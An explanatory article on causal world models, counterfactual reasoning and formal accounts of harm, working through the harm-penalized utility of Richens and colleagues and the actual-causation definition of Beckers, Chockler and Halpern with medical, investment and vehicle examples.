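# What a world model must get right to judge harm, regret and blame

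## What are interventions, counterfactuals and world models?

A world model is an agent's representation of how its environment responds to actions. A doctor's beliefs about the effects of a drug are a world model, and so is the part of a game-playing program that predicts the next position. An agent can use a world model to answer questions about interventions, which are actions that set some part of the environment from outside ("What will happen if I give this patient the drug?"). The model may or may not also let the agent answer counterfactual questions, which start from what did happen and ask how things would have gone had one thing been different ("This patient took the drug and died; would she have lived without it?").

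An agent that only wants the best expected result can choose its actions by predicting the effects of interventions. Judgments about past conduct often require counterfactuals too. On many accounts, judging whether a doctor harmed a patient, has reason to regret her choice, or is to blame for a death means comparing the actual outcome with the one a different choice would have brought.

### Two treatments for one disease

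*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a medical case. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

The survival rate under treatment 2 is 0.8. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients, and half of the other 40% survive because they would have lived anyway, so its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.8. Richens and colleagues say that doctors still favour treatment 1, because some patients who die after treatment 2 would have lived without it, which is not true of treatment 1.

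### Structural causal models

Stating that difference in mathematics takes a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define one by four ingredients:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- modelled variables, such as the treatment and the outcome;
- one function for each modelled variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and the background variables;
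- a probability distribution over the background variables.

The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the last ingredient. Once the background variables have their values, the functions determine everything else in the model.

Richens and colleagues give such a model for the two treatments in an appendix. It has three independent yes-or-no background factors. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they recover from the disease without treatment. Four in ten are resistant to treatment 1, so it has no effect on them. Two in ten are allergic to treatment 2. The function for the outcome has three clauses. An untreated patient lives if she is robust. A patient on treatment 1 lives if she is robust or not resistant. A patient on treatment 2 lives if she is not allergic.

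A unit is one complete setting of the background factors, for instance one patient on one occasion. In *Causal inference in statistics*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl explains that only the attributes that determine how a patient responds matter to the model, not her name. Three yes-or-no factors give eight possible units.

An intervention replaces the function for one variable with a constant and leaves the other functions and the background distribution unchanged. For example, a doctor's habits might determine who gets which treatment, but after the intervention written do(T = 2), everyone gets treatment 2. A unit's potential outcome is the outcome it has under a given intervention. If Y is 1 for survival and 0 for death, then Y0, Y1 and Y2 are one patient's outcomes with no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2. The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes for randomised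 experiments in 1923, before structural causal models existed, and Donald Rubin connected them with observational studies in 1974. In their tradition potential outcomes are primitive, whereas a structural causal model lets one calculate them.

The share of each of the eight units is the product of three probabilities. The first share, for example, is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8.

| Robust | Resistant to treatment 1 | Allergic to treatment 2 | Share of patients | Y0 | Y1 | Y2 |
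|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0.24 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 0.06 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | no | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the shares of the patients who live gives 0.5 for the Y0 column and 0.8 for each of the other two.

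A randomised trial, in which researchers assign treatments by lot, estimates exactly those column totals. It cannot uncover the rows, because each patient gets one treatment and so has one outcome on record. Pearl puts the obstacle simply: nobody can test the same death twice, once with the treatment and once without. If a trial records only survival, the two treatments look the same in it, however many patients enrol. (Autopsies might separate them, but then the researchers would be using evidence about how patients died as well as how many.)

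Wu and Wang (2026) state in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* that randomisation fixes the distribution of each potential outcome separately, but not their joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of outcomes in the same patient. In their example, there are two groups of patients in which 40% would survive untreated and 60% would survive with the same treatment. In the first group, the treatment saves 20% and harms nobody. In the second, it saves 50% and kills 30% who would otherwise have lived. Since 50 minus 30 is 20, the average effect in both groups is a 20-percentage-point increase in survival.

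### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which he pictures as the rungs of a ladder. A table in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) lists the typical activity for each level. The two treatments provide a query for each level.

- **Seeing.** Of the patients whose records show treatment 2, what share survived? In symbols this is P(Y = 1 | T = 2), and a pile of records is enough to answer it.
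- **Doing.** What share would survive if doctors gave treatment 2 to everyone? This is P(Y = 1 | do(T = 2)), and a randomised trial answers it.
- **Imagining.** This patient received treatment 2 and died. Would she have lived untreated? This is P(Y0 = 1 | T = 2, Y = 0). The outcome before the bar belongs to a different course of action from the one after it.

In the model of Richens and colleagues, the first two queries have the same answer, 0.8, because none of the hidden factors influences which treatment a patient gets. When a hidden factor does influence treatment, observing who took a drug and giving it to everyone can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it helps. Bareinboim and colleagues construct such a case with another hypothetical drug. Everyone with a natural resistance to the disease survives on this drug, and everyone without the resistance dies on it. Doctors prescribe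 it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure. Because the patients who take the drug are mostly resistant, 74% of them survived, against 32% of those who did not take it. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. On the top rung, the same model implies that about 2% of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it.

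Anyone who can answer the questions on the top rung of the ladder can also answer those below, because we can calculate a survival rate under an intervention from the joint distribution of potential outcomes by ignoring the other outcomes. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes moving down the ladder as a kind of projection. In the table of eight units, we can add up the rows to get the column totals, but we can't recover the rows from the totals. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, the lower rungs leave some questions on the higher ones unanswered.

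A diagram of causes, with probabilities attached to each variable, is enough to reason about interventions. According to Pearl, reasoning about counterfactuals requires the functions that relate causes to effects, or at least some of their properties. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) makes the same distinction.

### How to evaluate a counterfactual

Given the functions and the background distribution, a counterfactual has a definite probability, and a procedure in three steps finds it. An early statement of the procedure is in Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, a paper that dates from 1995. The steps now go by the names abduction, action and prediction:

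1. Infer the background factors from what happened.
2. Change the action, by replacing its function with the alternative.
3. Recompute the outcome, keeping the background factors as inferred.

The patient who died after treatment 2 must have been allergic, because only allergic patients die on that treatment. Robustness is independent of allergy in the model, so learning that she died leaves the probability that she was robust at 0.5. We then set the treatment to none. An untreated patient lives if she is robust, so the probability that she would have lived is 0.5. The table gives the same result, because deaths after treatment 2 make up four rows with a combined share of 0.20, and the two of those rows with Y0 = 1 have a combined share of 0.10, which is half.

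A man who died after treatment 1 must have been resistant and not robust, because every other patient survives that treatment. He would have died without it too, so the probability that he would have lived is zero.

The first step also matters for patients who did well. Suppose a man took treatment 1 and recovered. Robust patients are half of the population but 62.5% (0.5/0.8) of the survivors of treatment 1. So the probability that he would have recovered without treatment is 0.625, and the probability that the treatment saved him is 0.375. Someone who skipped the first step and used the overall survival rate of untreated patients would get 0.5 for both.

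In some models, a single observation determines the background. Pearl gives a linear example, in which the outcome equals a constant β times the dose, plus a term u that differs from person to person. Anyone who took dose x0 and had outcome y0 must have u = y0 − βx0. At dose x1, that person's outcome would therefore certainly have been y0 + β(x1 − x0).

People most easily go wrong at the second step, which Balke and Pearl illustrate with a firing squad. Bob and the other riflemen fire if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if anyone fires. In this case, Bob fired and the prisoner died. To work out whether the prisoner would have lived if Bob had not fired, we first infer from Bob's shot that the captain signalled. We then set Bob's action to "does not fire" by deleting the rule that ties it to the signal, while keeping the signal itself. The other riflemen still shoot, so the prisoner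 still dies. If we had kept the rule, we would have inferred from Bob not firing that the captain never signalled, and concluded that the prisoner would have lived. That inference would be sound if we had simply observed that Bob did not fire, but it is wrong when we are asking what his choice changed.

Sometimes the evidence fits more than one explanation. In a second version, the captain signals release but the prisoner dies anyway. Bob may have fired without an order, or the prisoner may have died of fright. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would have lived under the first explanation and died under the second, so whether he would have survived depends on which explanation is more probable.

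Wu and Wang say this requires a structural causal model of the process that produced the outcome and the ability to work out the background factors from it. The example of the two treatments assumes both, but a real clinic seldom has either.

### Coarse models

Many artificial agents use simpler models. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions to take, the standard world model lists the probability of each next state and the expected reward, given the present state and the action. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) observe in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that such a model covers only one rung of the ladder, while a structural causal model of the same environment covers all three. For the disease, the list would contain three numbers, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. They are enough to choose an action that maximises the chance of survival, but not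 to determine whether the patient who died would have survived under a different action.

A model with functions and background factors can still leave out a lot. On the same account, which factors count as background depends on the agent. A physician must treat a patient's DNA as part of the unmodelled background unless a genetic test is available. A structural causal model may also itself summarise a more detailed model, such as a system of differential equations. The three-factor model of the disease, for example, reduces a great deal of immunology to the word "allergic".

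A coarse model merges or omits some of the variables, or values of variables, in a more detailed model of the same system. Some omissions don't matter. If the only options are treatment 2 and no treatment, a modeller can drop resistance to treatment 1 without changing any answer about those two options.

Other simplifications introduce errors that don't show up in the survival rates. Suppose the modeller merges the three factors into a single score for the severity of the illness, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Untreated patients survive if their score is below 0.5, and patients on either treatment survive if it is below 0.8. The survival rates are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, as before, so a doctor can still use the model to predict the effect of each treatment correctly. But consider again the patient who died after treatment 2. In the detailed model, she had a one-half chance of surviving untreated.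 In this model, her score must have been at least 0.8, so she would certainly have died untreated, and an agent using the model would always clear the doctor in such cases.

Both simplifications preserved the model's predictions about actions, but only one was harmless. Accurate predictions about actions therefore don't show what a model can safely drop. What can a model leave out and still judge harm, regret and blame correctly?

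## How is harm measured against what would have happened otherwise?

According to the counterfactual comparative account, the best-known philosophical definition of harm, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) compares how well off she is as a result of the event with how well off she is in the closest possible world where it doesn't occur. If the patient who died after treatment 2 was robust, the treatment harmed her, because she would have lived without it. Treatment 1 didn't harm the man who died after it, because he would have died anyway.

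Philosophers dispute the account. Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, replies to five objections, including that it blurs the line between harming people and merely failing to benefit them. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Bob would have been happier if she had given them to him. Read literally, the account implies that Alice harmed Bob. Hanna defends the account against this omission problem and against the pre-emption problem, in which something else would have done the same damage anyway. A 2018 paper called *Harm* argues that his defence fails and that both problems have the same root.

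### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues turn the account into a number. Let a be the action the agent took, y the outcome, and x the context, meaning everything relevant that the action can't influence, such as the patient's medical history. U is the utility function of the person affected, and ā is the default action, the alternative against which we measure harm. Then the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

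where the sum runs over every outcome y\* that the default action might have brought. The probability comes from the three-step procedure for counterfactuals, with the default as the alternative action. The second factor is the utility the person missed. Taking the maximum with zero means that only outcomes better than the actual one count towards harm. The formula for benefit, b(a, x, y), is the same with the two utilities swapped.

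Here the default is no treatment, survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0. The patient who died after treatment 2 would have lived untreated with probability 0.5, so the harm is 0.5. She was either robust or not, and the 0.5 reflects our uncertainty about which. The man who recovered on treatment 1 suffered no harm, and his benefit is 0.375, the probability that the treatment saved him.

To judge an action in advance, we average the harm over the outcomes it might have. With these utilities, the expected harm is P(Yā = 1, Ya = 0), the share of patients who die under the action but would have lived under the default. We can read it off the table of eight units:

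- **Treatment 1.** No row has Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0, so the expected harm is 0. The expected benefit is 0.30.
- **Treatment 2.** Two rows have Y0 = 1 and Y2 = 0, with shares of 0.06 and 0.04, so the expected harm is 0.10. The expected benefit is 0.40.

Out of 1,000 patients, treatment 1 saves 300 and kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Treatment 2 saves 400 but kills 100 who would have lived. The coarse model, with its single severity score, would wrongly put treatment 2's expected harm at 0.

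### Why trials reveal only the difference

For both treatments, benefit minus harm is 0.30, which is also the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues generalises this:

E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x] = E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x]

To prove it, take a single unit, with utility u under the action and v under the default. Its benefit is max{0, u − v} and its harm is max{0, v − u}. At most one of these is above zero, so benefit minus harm is always u − v. Now average over all units. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, which leaves the average of u minus the average of v. Each average concerns one action only, so the joint law of the two outcomes has dropped out. (The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Otherwise the people who received the action might have fared differently under the default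 from everyone else.)

A randomised trial therefore measures benefit minus harm, but not the size of either. It also follows that an agent maximising expected utility is indifferent to harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit. Treatment 2 saves 100 more patients per 1,000 than treatment 1 but also kills 100 more, so such an agent has no reason to prefer either.

### Penalizing harm

Richens and colleagues propose that the agent maximise a harm-penalized utility instead:

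V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ h(a, x, y)

The weight λ is the agent's harm aversion. When λ is zero, V is ordinary utility, and a negative λ would make the agent seek out harm. By Theorem 1, the expected value of V equals E[U | ā, x] + E[b | a, x] − (1 + λ) E[h | a, x], so the agent requires 1 + λ units of benefit to offset each unit of harm.

At λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, which matches the doctors' preference. If treatment 1 is unavailable, the agent must choose between treatment 2, which scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, and doing nothing, which scores 0.5. It gives treatment 2 as long as λ is below 3. Above that, it leaves patients untreated, even though fewer survive.

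### Can a hand-written penalty do the same job?

To compute the harm term, the agent needs a structural causal model. A designer who knows about the allergy could instead write the penalty in by hand, for example by scoring a death after treatment 2 as −0.5 instead of 0. Treatment 2 would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as its harm-penalized utility at λ = 1. Richens and colleagues call this kind of objective factual, because it scores only the action, the context and the outcome. Their other three theorems concern whether such an objective remains safe when the environment changes.

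They call an action strictly harmful if some other action offers at least as much expected utility and strictly less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

According to Theorem 2, an agent that maximizes expected harm-penalized utility never chooses a strictly harmful action if λ is above zero. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The other action would then have a higher expected harm-penalized utility, so the agent would not choose the harmful one. This assumes that the agent calculates harm with the right causal model.

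Theorem 3 shows that maximising a person's own utility becomes a strictly harmful objective under some change in how outcomes arise. It assumes that, for the default and at least one other action, the best outcome under each is better than the worst outcome under the other. This assumption fails, for example, for someone who would rather die treated than live untreated. The proof constructs a case where the two actions have equal expected utility, both outcomes depend partly on chance, and each person's outcome under one action is independent of their outcome under the other. Some people then do badly under the alternative who would have done well under the default, so the alternative has positive expected harm. The default has none because harm is measured against it, but a utility maximiser may pick either action because their expected utilities are equal.

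Theorem 4 extends the result to every factual objective, if the same condition holds for the default and two other actions. The two treatments can illustrate the proof in a new population, where treatment 1 cures every patient who isn't robust but kills four in ten of those who are. Only patients who aren't robust can be allergic to treatment 2, and four in ten of them are. The survival rate is still 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with either treatment. But now treatment 2 kills nobody who would have lived untreated, while treatment 1 kills 20% of all patients, all of whom would have lived untreated.

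The designer's hand-written penalty still gives 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.7 for treatment 2, so the agent chooses the harmful one. Retraining doesn't help, since the new survival data look just like the old. Reversing the penalty would fix the agent's choice in this population but make it wrong in the first. Richens and colleagues construct such a pair of environments for any factual objective. Every action has the same outcome probabilities in both environments, but which of the two non-default actions is more harmful changes from one to the other. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both, so it must rank them incorrectly in at least one.

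The theorems have a narrow scope. If an agent maximises the person's own expected utility, no other action can have higher expected utility than its choice, so it can be strictly harmful only when another action ties exactly. A slight change in the probabilities would break the tie. The definition of strict harm is also lenient. If treatment 2 had a survival rate of 0.801 and treatment 1 had 0.800, treatment 2 would no longer count as strictly harmful, though many doctors would still object to it.

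Theorem 4 also has a gap. In its proof, the agent can choose only between the two non-default actions, or between one of them and a lottery over the other and the default. If the default itself is available, an objective that rewards only the default is never strictly harmful, because the default has zero harm and no action can have less. That objective would be useless, but it is factual, so the theorem needs a restriction that its statement leaves out.

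The theorems also don't show how often dangerous shifts occur. But the main argument still holds despite these objections. Every outcome probability can be the same in two environments even though the harmful action is different, and a factual objective can't be used to distinguish them.

### An investment assistant

Designers often make agents cautious by penalizing risk, which requires no counterfactuals. Richens and colleagues compare this with harm aversion in a hypothetical case. Alice has invested $80, and her return follows a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and refund her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

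An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts the variance times a weight from the expected return, never makes the clever trade, even though the trade can only help Alice. The trade doesn't change the variance, and another option always scores better. If the assistant is only mildly risk-averse, that option is a larger investment, and if it is more risk-averse, it is cancelling the investment, which removes the variance. According to the formulas in the appendix, the assistant switches directly from multiplying the investment by 1.6 to cancelling it when the weight on variance passes 0.0031.

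The harm-averse assistant never cancels. It compares Alice's return with what she would have had in the same market without its help, so it doesn't treat the market's own ups and downs as harm.

A harm-averse assistant can still take large risks. Multiplying the investment by 20 adds $1,900 to the expected return and has an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant does it at any harm aversion λ below about 11.9. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. Someone who fears ruin would also want a penalty on risk.

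### The best dose of an antipsychotic

In the investment case, Alice can look up how the market moved and work out what she would have earned. In a drug trial, no one can look up how a patient would have done under a different treatment. Richens and colleagues still apply their method to the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a dose-response curve from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016). Crippa and Orsini pooled five randomised trials in schizoaffective patients, which measured symptoms on a scale of 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. The average improvement over placebo peaks at 10.4 points, at 19.3 mg a day.

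Richens and colleagues model a patient's improvement at dose a as

y = θ1 a + θ2 f(a) + ε

where f is a fixed curve, θ1 and θ2 are random coefficients, and ε is noise. Utility is the improvement in points, and the default is a dose of zero. With no harm aversion, the best dose is 19.3 mg. At λ = 100 it falls to 17.3 mg. Near the peak, the average effect barely changes with the dose, but the expected harm changes steeply. A dose with 0.2% less effect halves the harm, and one with 2% less effect reduces it by 90%.

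These percentages are of a very small quantity. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is only about 0.005 points, compared with an average improvement of 10.4 points, so lowering the dose by 2 mg takes a λ of 100.

The figure also probably does not measure harm to patients. The model's variances for θ1 and θ2 are 0.03 and 0.10. In Crippa and Orsini's analysis, these describe uncertainty in the pooled estimates, meaning how far the average curve might be from the truth. Richens and colleagues treat them as differences between patients. They also treat the two coefficients as independent, for simplicity, whereas Crippa and Orsini report a negative covariance, which makes the total effect much less uncertain. If we instead take the uncertainty from Crippa and Orsini's confidence interval at the peak (7.5 to 13.3 points), the expected harm is less than a billionth of a point.

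An even bigger problem is that the model assumes a patient's θ1, θ2 and ε stay the same when the dose changes. The noise, ε, therefore cancels out when doses are compared, and the effect of 19.3 mg has a standard deviation of only about 4 points. Within each dose group of the trials, patients' improvements had standard deviations of 18 to 29 points, and the model attributes nearly all of that variation to ε. The trial data can't show whether this assumption is true, because each patient was in only one dose group.

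Suppose instead that each patient's noise at one dose was independent of her noise at another, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average and spread at each dose, which the trials measure, could stay the same. But the expected harm at 19.3 mg would be about 6.8 points, more than a thousand times higher, and at any λ above about 1.5 the best choice would be no drug. Full independence is implausible, since patients who do badly at one dose probably tend to do badly at others. The truth is presumably somewhere between these two assumptions, but the trials' measurements can't determine where.

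The same issue undermines the paper's example of a distributional shift. Richens and colleagues add a new source of variation, which is strong in untreated patients and fades as the dose rises. They report that a risk-averse agent then chooses a less effective and more harmful dose than the 19.3 mg a utility maximiser would pick. Such an agent could choose 17.3 mg. If we keep the new variation as a separate background factor, as their equation does, the expected harm is about 0.63 points at 17.3 mg and 0.88 at 19.3 mg, so the risk-averse agent does less harm. If we merge it with the variation in θ1 and θ2 into a single factor, the figures are 0.14 and 0.10, so the risk-averse agent does more harm, as they report. Both versions predict the same distribution of outcomes at every dose.

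### Choosing the default

The verdict also depends on the default action. Richens and colleagues leave this choice to whoever is asking about harm, much as researchers choose a control group for a trial. They resolve the omission problem the same way. Alice has no duty to give Bob her golf clubs, so the default is that she keeps them, and keeping them does no harm because it is the default. If Alice were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. The formula doesn't determine what Alice owes Bob, so someone has to decide that before applying it.

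For the two treatments, the table of eight units gives the expected harm of each action under each default:

| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

A bystander who leaves a patient untreated does no harm if the default is no treatment. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, that treatment is the natural default. If she leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies, the harm is 0.6, because treatment 1 would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated.

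If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the harmful one. At λ = 1 it scores 0.64, against 0.80 for treatment 2. So the doctors' preference for treatment 1 depends on not taking treatment 2 as the baseline. Richens and colleagues argue that even where treatment 2 is standard practice, someone who asks whether the drug harmed a patient usually means compared with no treatment. That seems right for a question about the drug, but less obviously right for one about the doctor. (A rival definition by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern considers every alternative the agent had, so treatment 1 can count as harmful too.)

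Later papers differ on whether to measure harm against a fixed default action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still uses a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions where one does better on average, and defines the harm rate as the share of people who would do worse under that action than under the other. This share can be large if the effect varies a lot from person to person.

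Changing the default from one comparison to the next can lead in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, construct an example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

- **No treatment.** One in six patients dies within a year, and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- **Strong antibiotics.** Half of the patients recover, with side effects. The other half develop tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics.
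- **Weak antibiotics.** One in six recovers without side effects. The rest develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics.

Sawant and Stensrud rank both drug-resistant forms of tuberculosis as worse than latent tuberculosis but better than death, with resistance to strong drugs the worse of the two. Their rule is to adopt a new treatment if at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. Between a half and two-thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between a half and two-thirds do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two-thirds and five-sixths do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

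The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses. Harm-penalized utility avoids this as long as λ isn't negative. The default has no harm relative to itself, so the agent abandons it only for an action with higher expected utility, and a series of such switches can never return to its starting point. However, the agent does favour the default. At λ = 1, it keeps whichever of treatments 1 and 2 is already in place.

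Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition of harm, which doesn't use counterfactuals. A treatment is harmful by this definition if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. A trial can establish this, and the definition always ranks treatments consistently. But it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, which is what counterfactuals were introduced to do.

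Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, argue that counterfactual preferences in general are coherent. They let preferences range over what would happen under each decision, not just what does happen. They prove that expected counterfactual utility then satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk. When they map these preferences onto realised outcomes alone, the resulting preferences can depend on which options are available.

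The default also affects how much a modeller can simplify the model. Suppose a hospital uses treatment 1 as its default and wants to know the expected harm of treatment 2. The modeller can merge robustness and resistance into a single factor, whether the patient would survive treatment 1, and still get the right answer, 0.16. But if the hospital later asks what fraction of patients would survive untreated but die from treatment 2, the modeller can't get the right answer, 0.10, from the merged model, because it no longer records who is robust.

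## When does an action harm someone who would have suffered anyway?

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients through an allergic reaction. Half of them would have died of the disease without it, so the formula of Richens and colleagues counts only the other half and gives an expected harm of 0.10, even though the drug killed all of them. This pattern, in which one cause produces an outcome that another would otherwise have produced, is called pre-emption.

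If an action can harm someone who would have suffered anyway, we need an alternative to the counterfactual account of harm. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) describes the causal account as a popular alternative. On this account, an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. This helps only if "causes" means something other than that she would have been better off without the event. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) bases its definition of harm on a definition of causation from the literature on causal models.

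In one example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone has found two camps close together. One holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to attack them. If the drone does nothing, all the refugees will certainly die. Bombing the rebels is their only chance, but the drone can't tell which camp is which. It bombs one and hits the refugees. Beckers and colleagues think the bombing clearly harmed the refugees, even though a simple comparison with doing nothing would show no harm, because they would have died anyway.

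### Actual causes

The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test: would the outcome have failed to occur but for the event? The bombing fails it because of the rebels. Halpern and Pearl worked out a definition for such cases, and Halpern later modified it. Beckers and colleagues state the modified version as a contrast. In a given unit, X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of O = o rather than O = o′ if three conditions hold:

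- AC1. X = x and O = o both actually happened.
- AC2. There is a set W of modelled variables, possibly empty, such that if X had been x′ while every variable in W kept its actual value, the outcome would have been o′, which differs from o.
- AC3. X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would satisfy AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant details from a cause, and it holds automatically when X is a single variable. AC2 is the main condition. It lets us hold a set of variables, W, fixed while we change the action, but only at the values they actually had. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

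To apply this to the drone, the model must record who killed the refugees. Beckers and colleagues write out the equations for a case with the same structure, in which Batman dies of a heart attack and a cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Adapted to the drone, their equations are:

- KilledByBomb = Bomb
- KilledByRebels = Rebels and not KilledByBomb
- Dead = KilledByBomb or KilledByRebels

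The drone did bomb, so KilledByRebels is 0. If the drone had not bombed and we hold nothing fixed, KilledByRebels becomes 1 and the refugees still die. But AC2 also allows us to hold KilledByRebels at its actual value of 0, since the rebels killed nobody. The refugees then live without the bombing, so the bombing is an actual cause of their deaths.

The rebels' plan to attack is not a cause. If we remove it, the bomb still kills everyone, and holding KilledByBomb at its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. The difference comes from "not KilledByBomb" in the second equation, which encodes the fact that the bomb killed everyone before the rebels could.

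### From causing to harming

The definition of harm adds two things to the causal model: a utility function u, scaled from 0 to 1, and a default utility d, below which an outcome can count as harm. The action X = x, with outcome O = o, harms a person if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- H1. u(O = o) < d.
- H2. Taking x instead of x′ is an actual cause of the person ending up with o instead of some outcome o′ that has a higher utility.

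It strictly harms the person if, in addition:

- H3. u(O = o) ≤ u(O = o″), where o″ is the outcome that X = x′ would have brought with nothing held fixed.

For the refugees, let life have utility 1 and death utility 0, with a default utility of 1. H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because the refugees would have been no better or worse off without the bomb. The drone therefore strictly harmed them.

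The default utility handles the omission problem, much as the default action does for Richens and colleagues. If Bob has no claim to Alice's golf clubs, the default is the utility of not having them, so H1 fails when she keeps them. Beckers and colleagues do not say how to choose the default, d. They regard this as a strength, because people who disagree about harm often disagree about the default. For example, two people may agree on every fact about a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain, and disagree only about the default.

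H2 is needed because the default may be unattainable. Suppose the default is full health, but surgery can bring only temporary relief. A successful operation leaves the patient below the default but doesn't harm him, because he had no better option.

H3 matters in cases like their autonomous car example. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead that it will hit within 8 seconds, but Bob, the driver, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures him less badly than the collision would have. We can set his utility to 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, with a default of 1.

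If the car's only options were the fence and doing nothing, hitting the fence pre-empted the collision. Holding fixed the fact that no collision occurred, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had done nothing, so H1 and H2 hold and the car harmed him. But doing nothing would actually have led to the collision, so H3 fails. The car didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

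Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. This adds a third option to the model. If he is right about his driving, alerting him would have left him unhurt with nothing held fixed, so the car strictly harmed him. The definition identifies what is in dispute, namely whether alerting Bob was an option and what he would have done, but it doesn't settle either question.

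When the car can only swerve or crash, strict harm seems the better guide. It is strange to say that the car harmed Bob on the grounds that he would have been fine if it had done neither, when that was not an option.

### Two counts of the deaths under treatment 2

We can now return to the patients who die after treatment 2. Suppose first that the only alternative is no treatment. As with the drone, we add two variables:

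- KilledByDrug is 1 if the patient takes treatment 2 and is allergic.
- KilledByDisease is 1 if she is not robust, no treatment has cured her, and the drug has not already killed her.

A patient dies if either the drug or the disease kills her. Half of the patients who die after treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, are robust, meaning they would have lived untreated, so the drug is a but-for cause of their deaths. The other 10% are not robust and would have died of the disease without the drug. For them, the variable KilledByDisease is actually 0, because the drug killed them first. If we hold it at 0 and remove the drug, they live. The drug is therefore an actual cause of death for all 20%.

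Plain comparison and actual causation also require different knowledge. We must know how many of the dead were robust to get the 10%, and no trial can reveal that. The 20% requires knowing only that the drug killed them, which an autopsy might show.

The 20% comes from *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which also considers treatment 1 as an alternative. The paper sets the default utility to that of a cured patient, since such effective treatments exist. It concludes that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, those who die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. Richens and colleagues put the figure at 0.

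The table of eight units shows where the differences come from:

| Share of patients harmed by | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison with no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Plain comparison with every alternative | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Actual causation, every alternative | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

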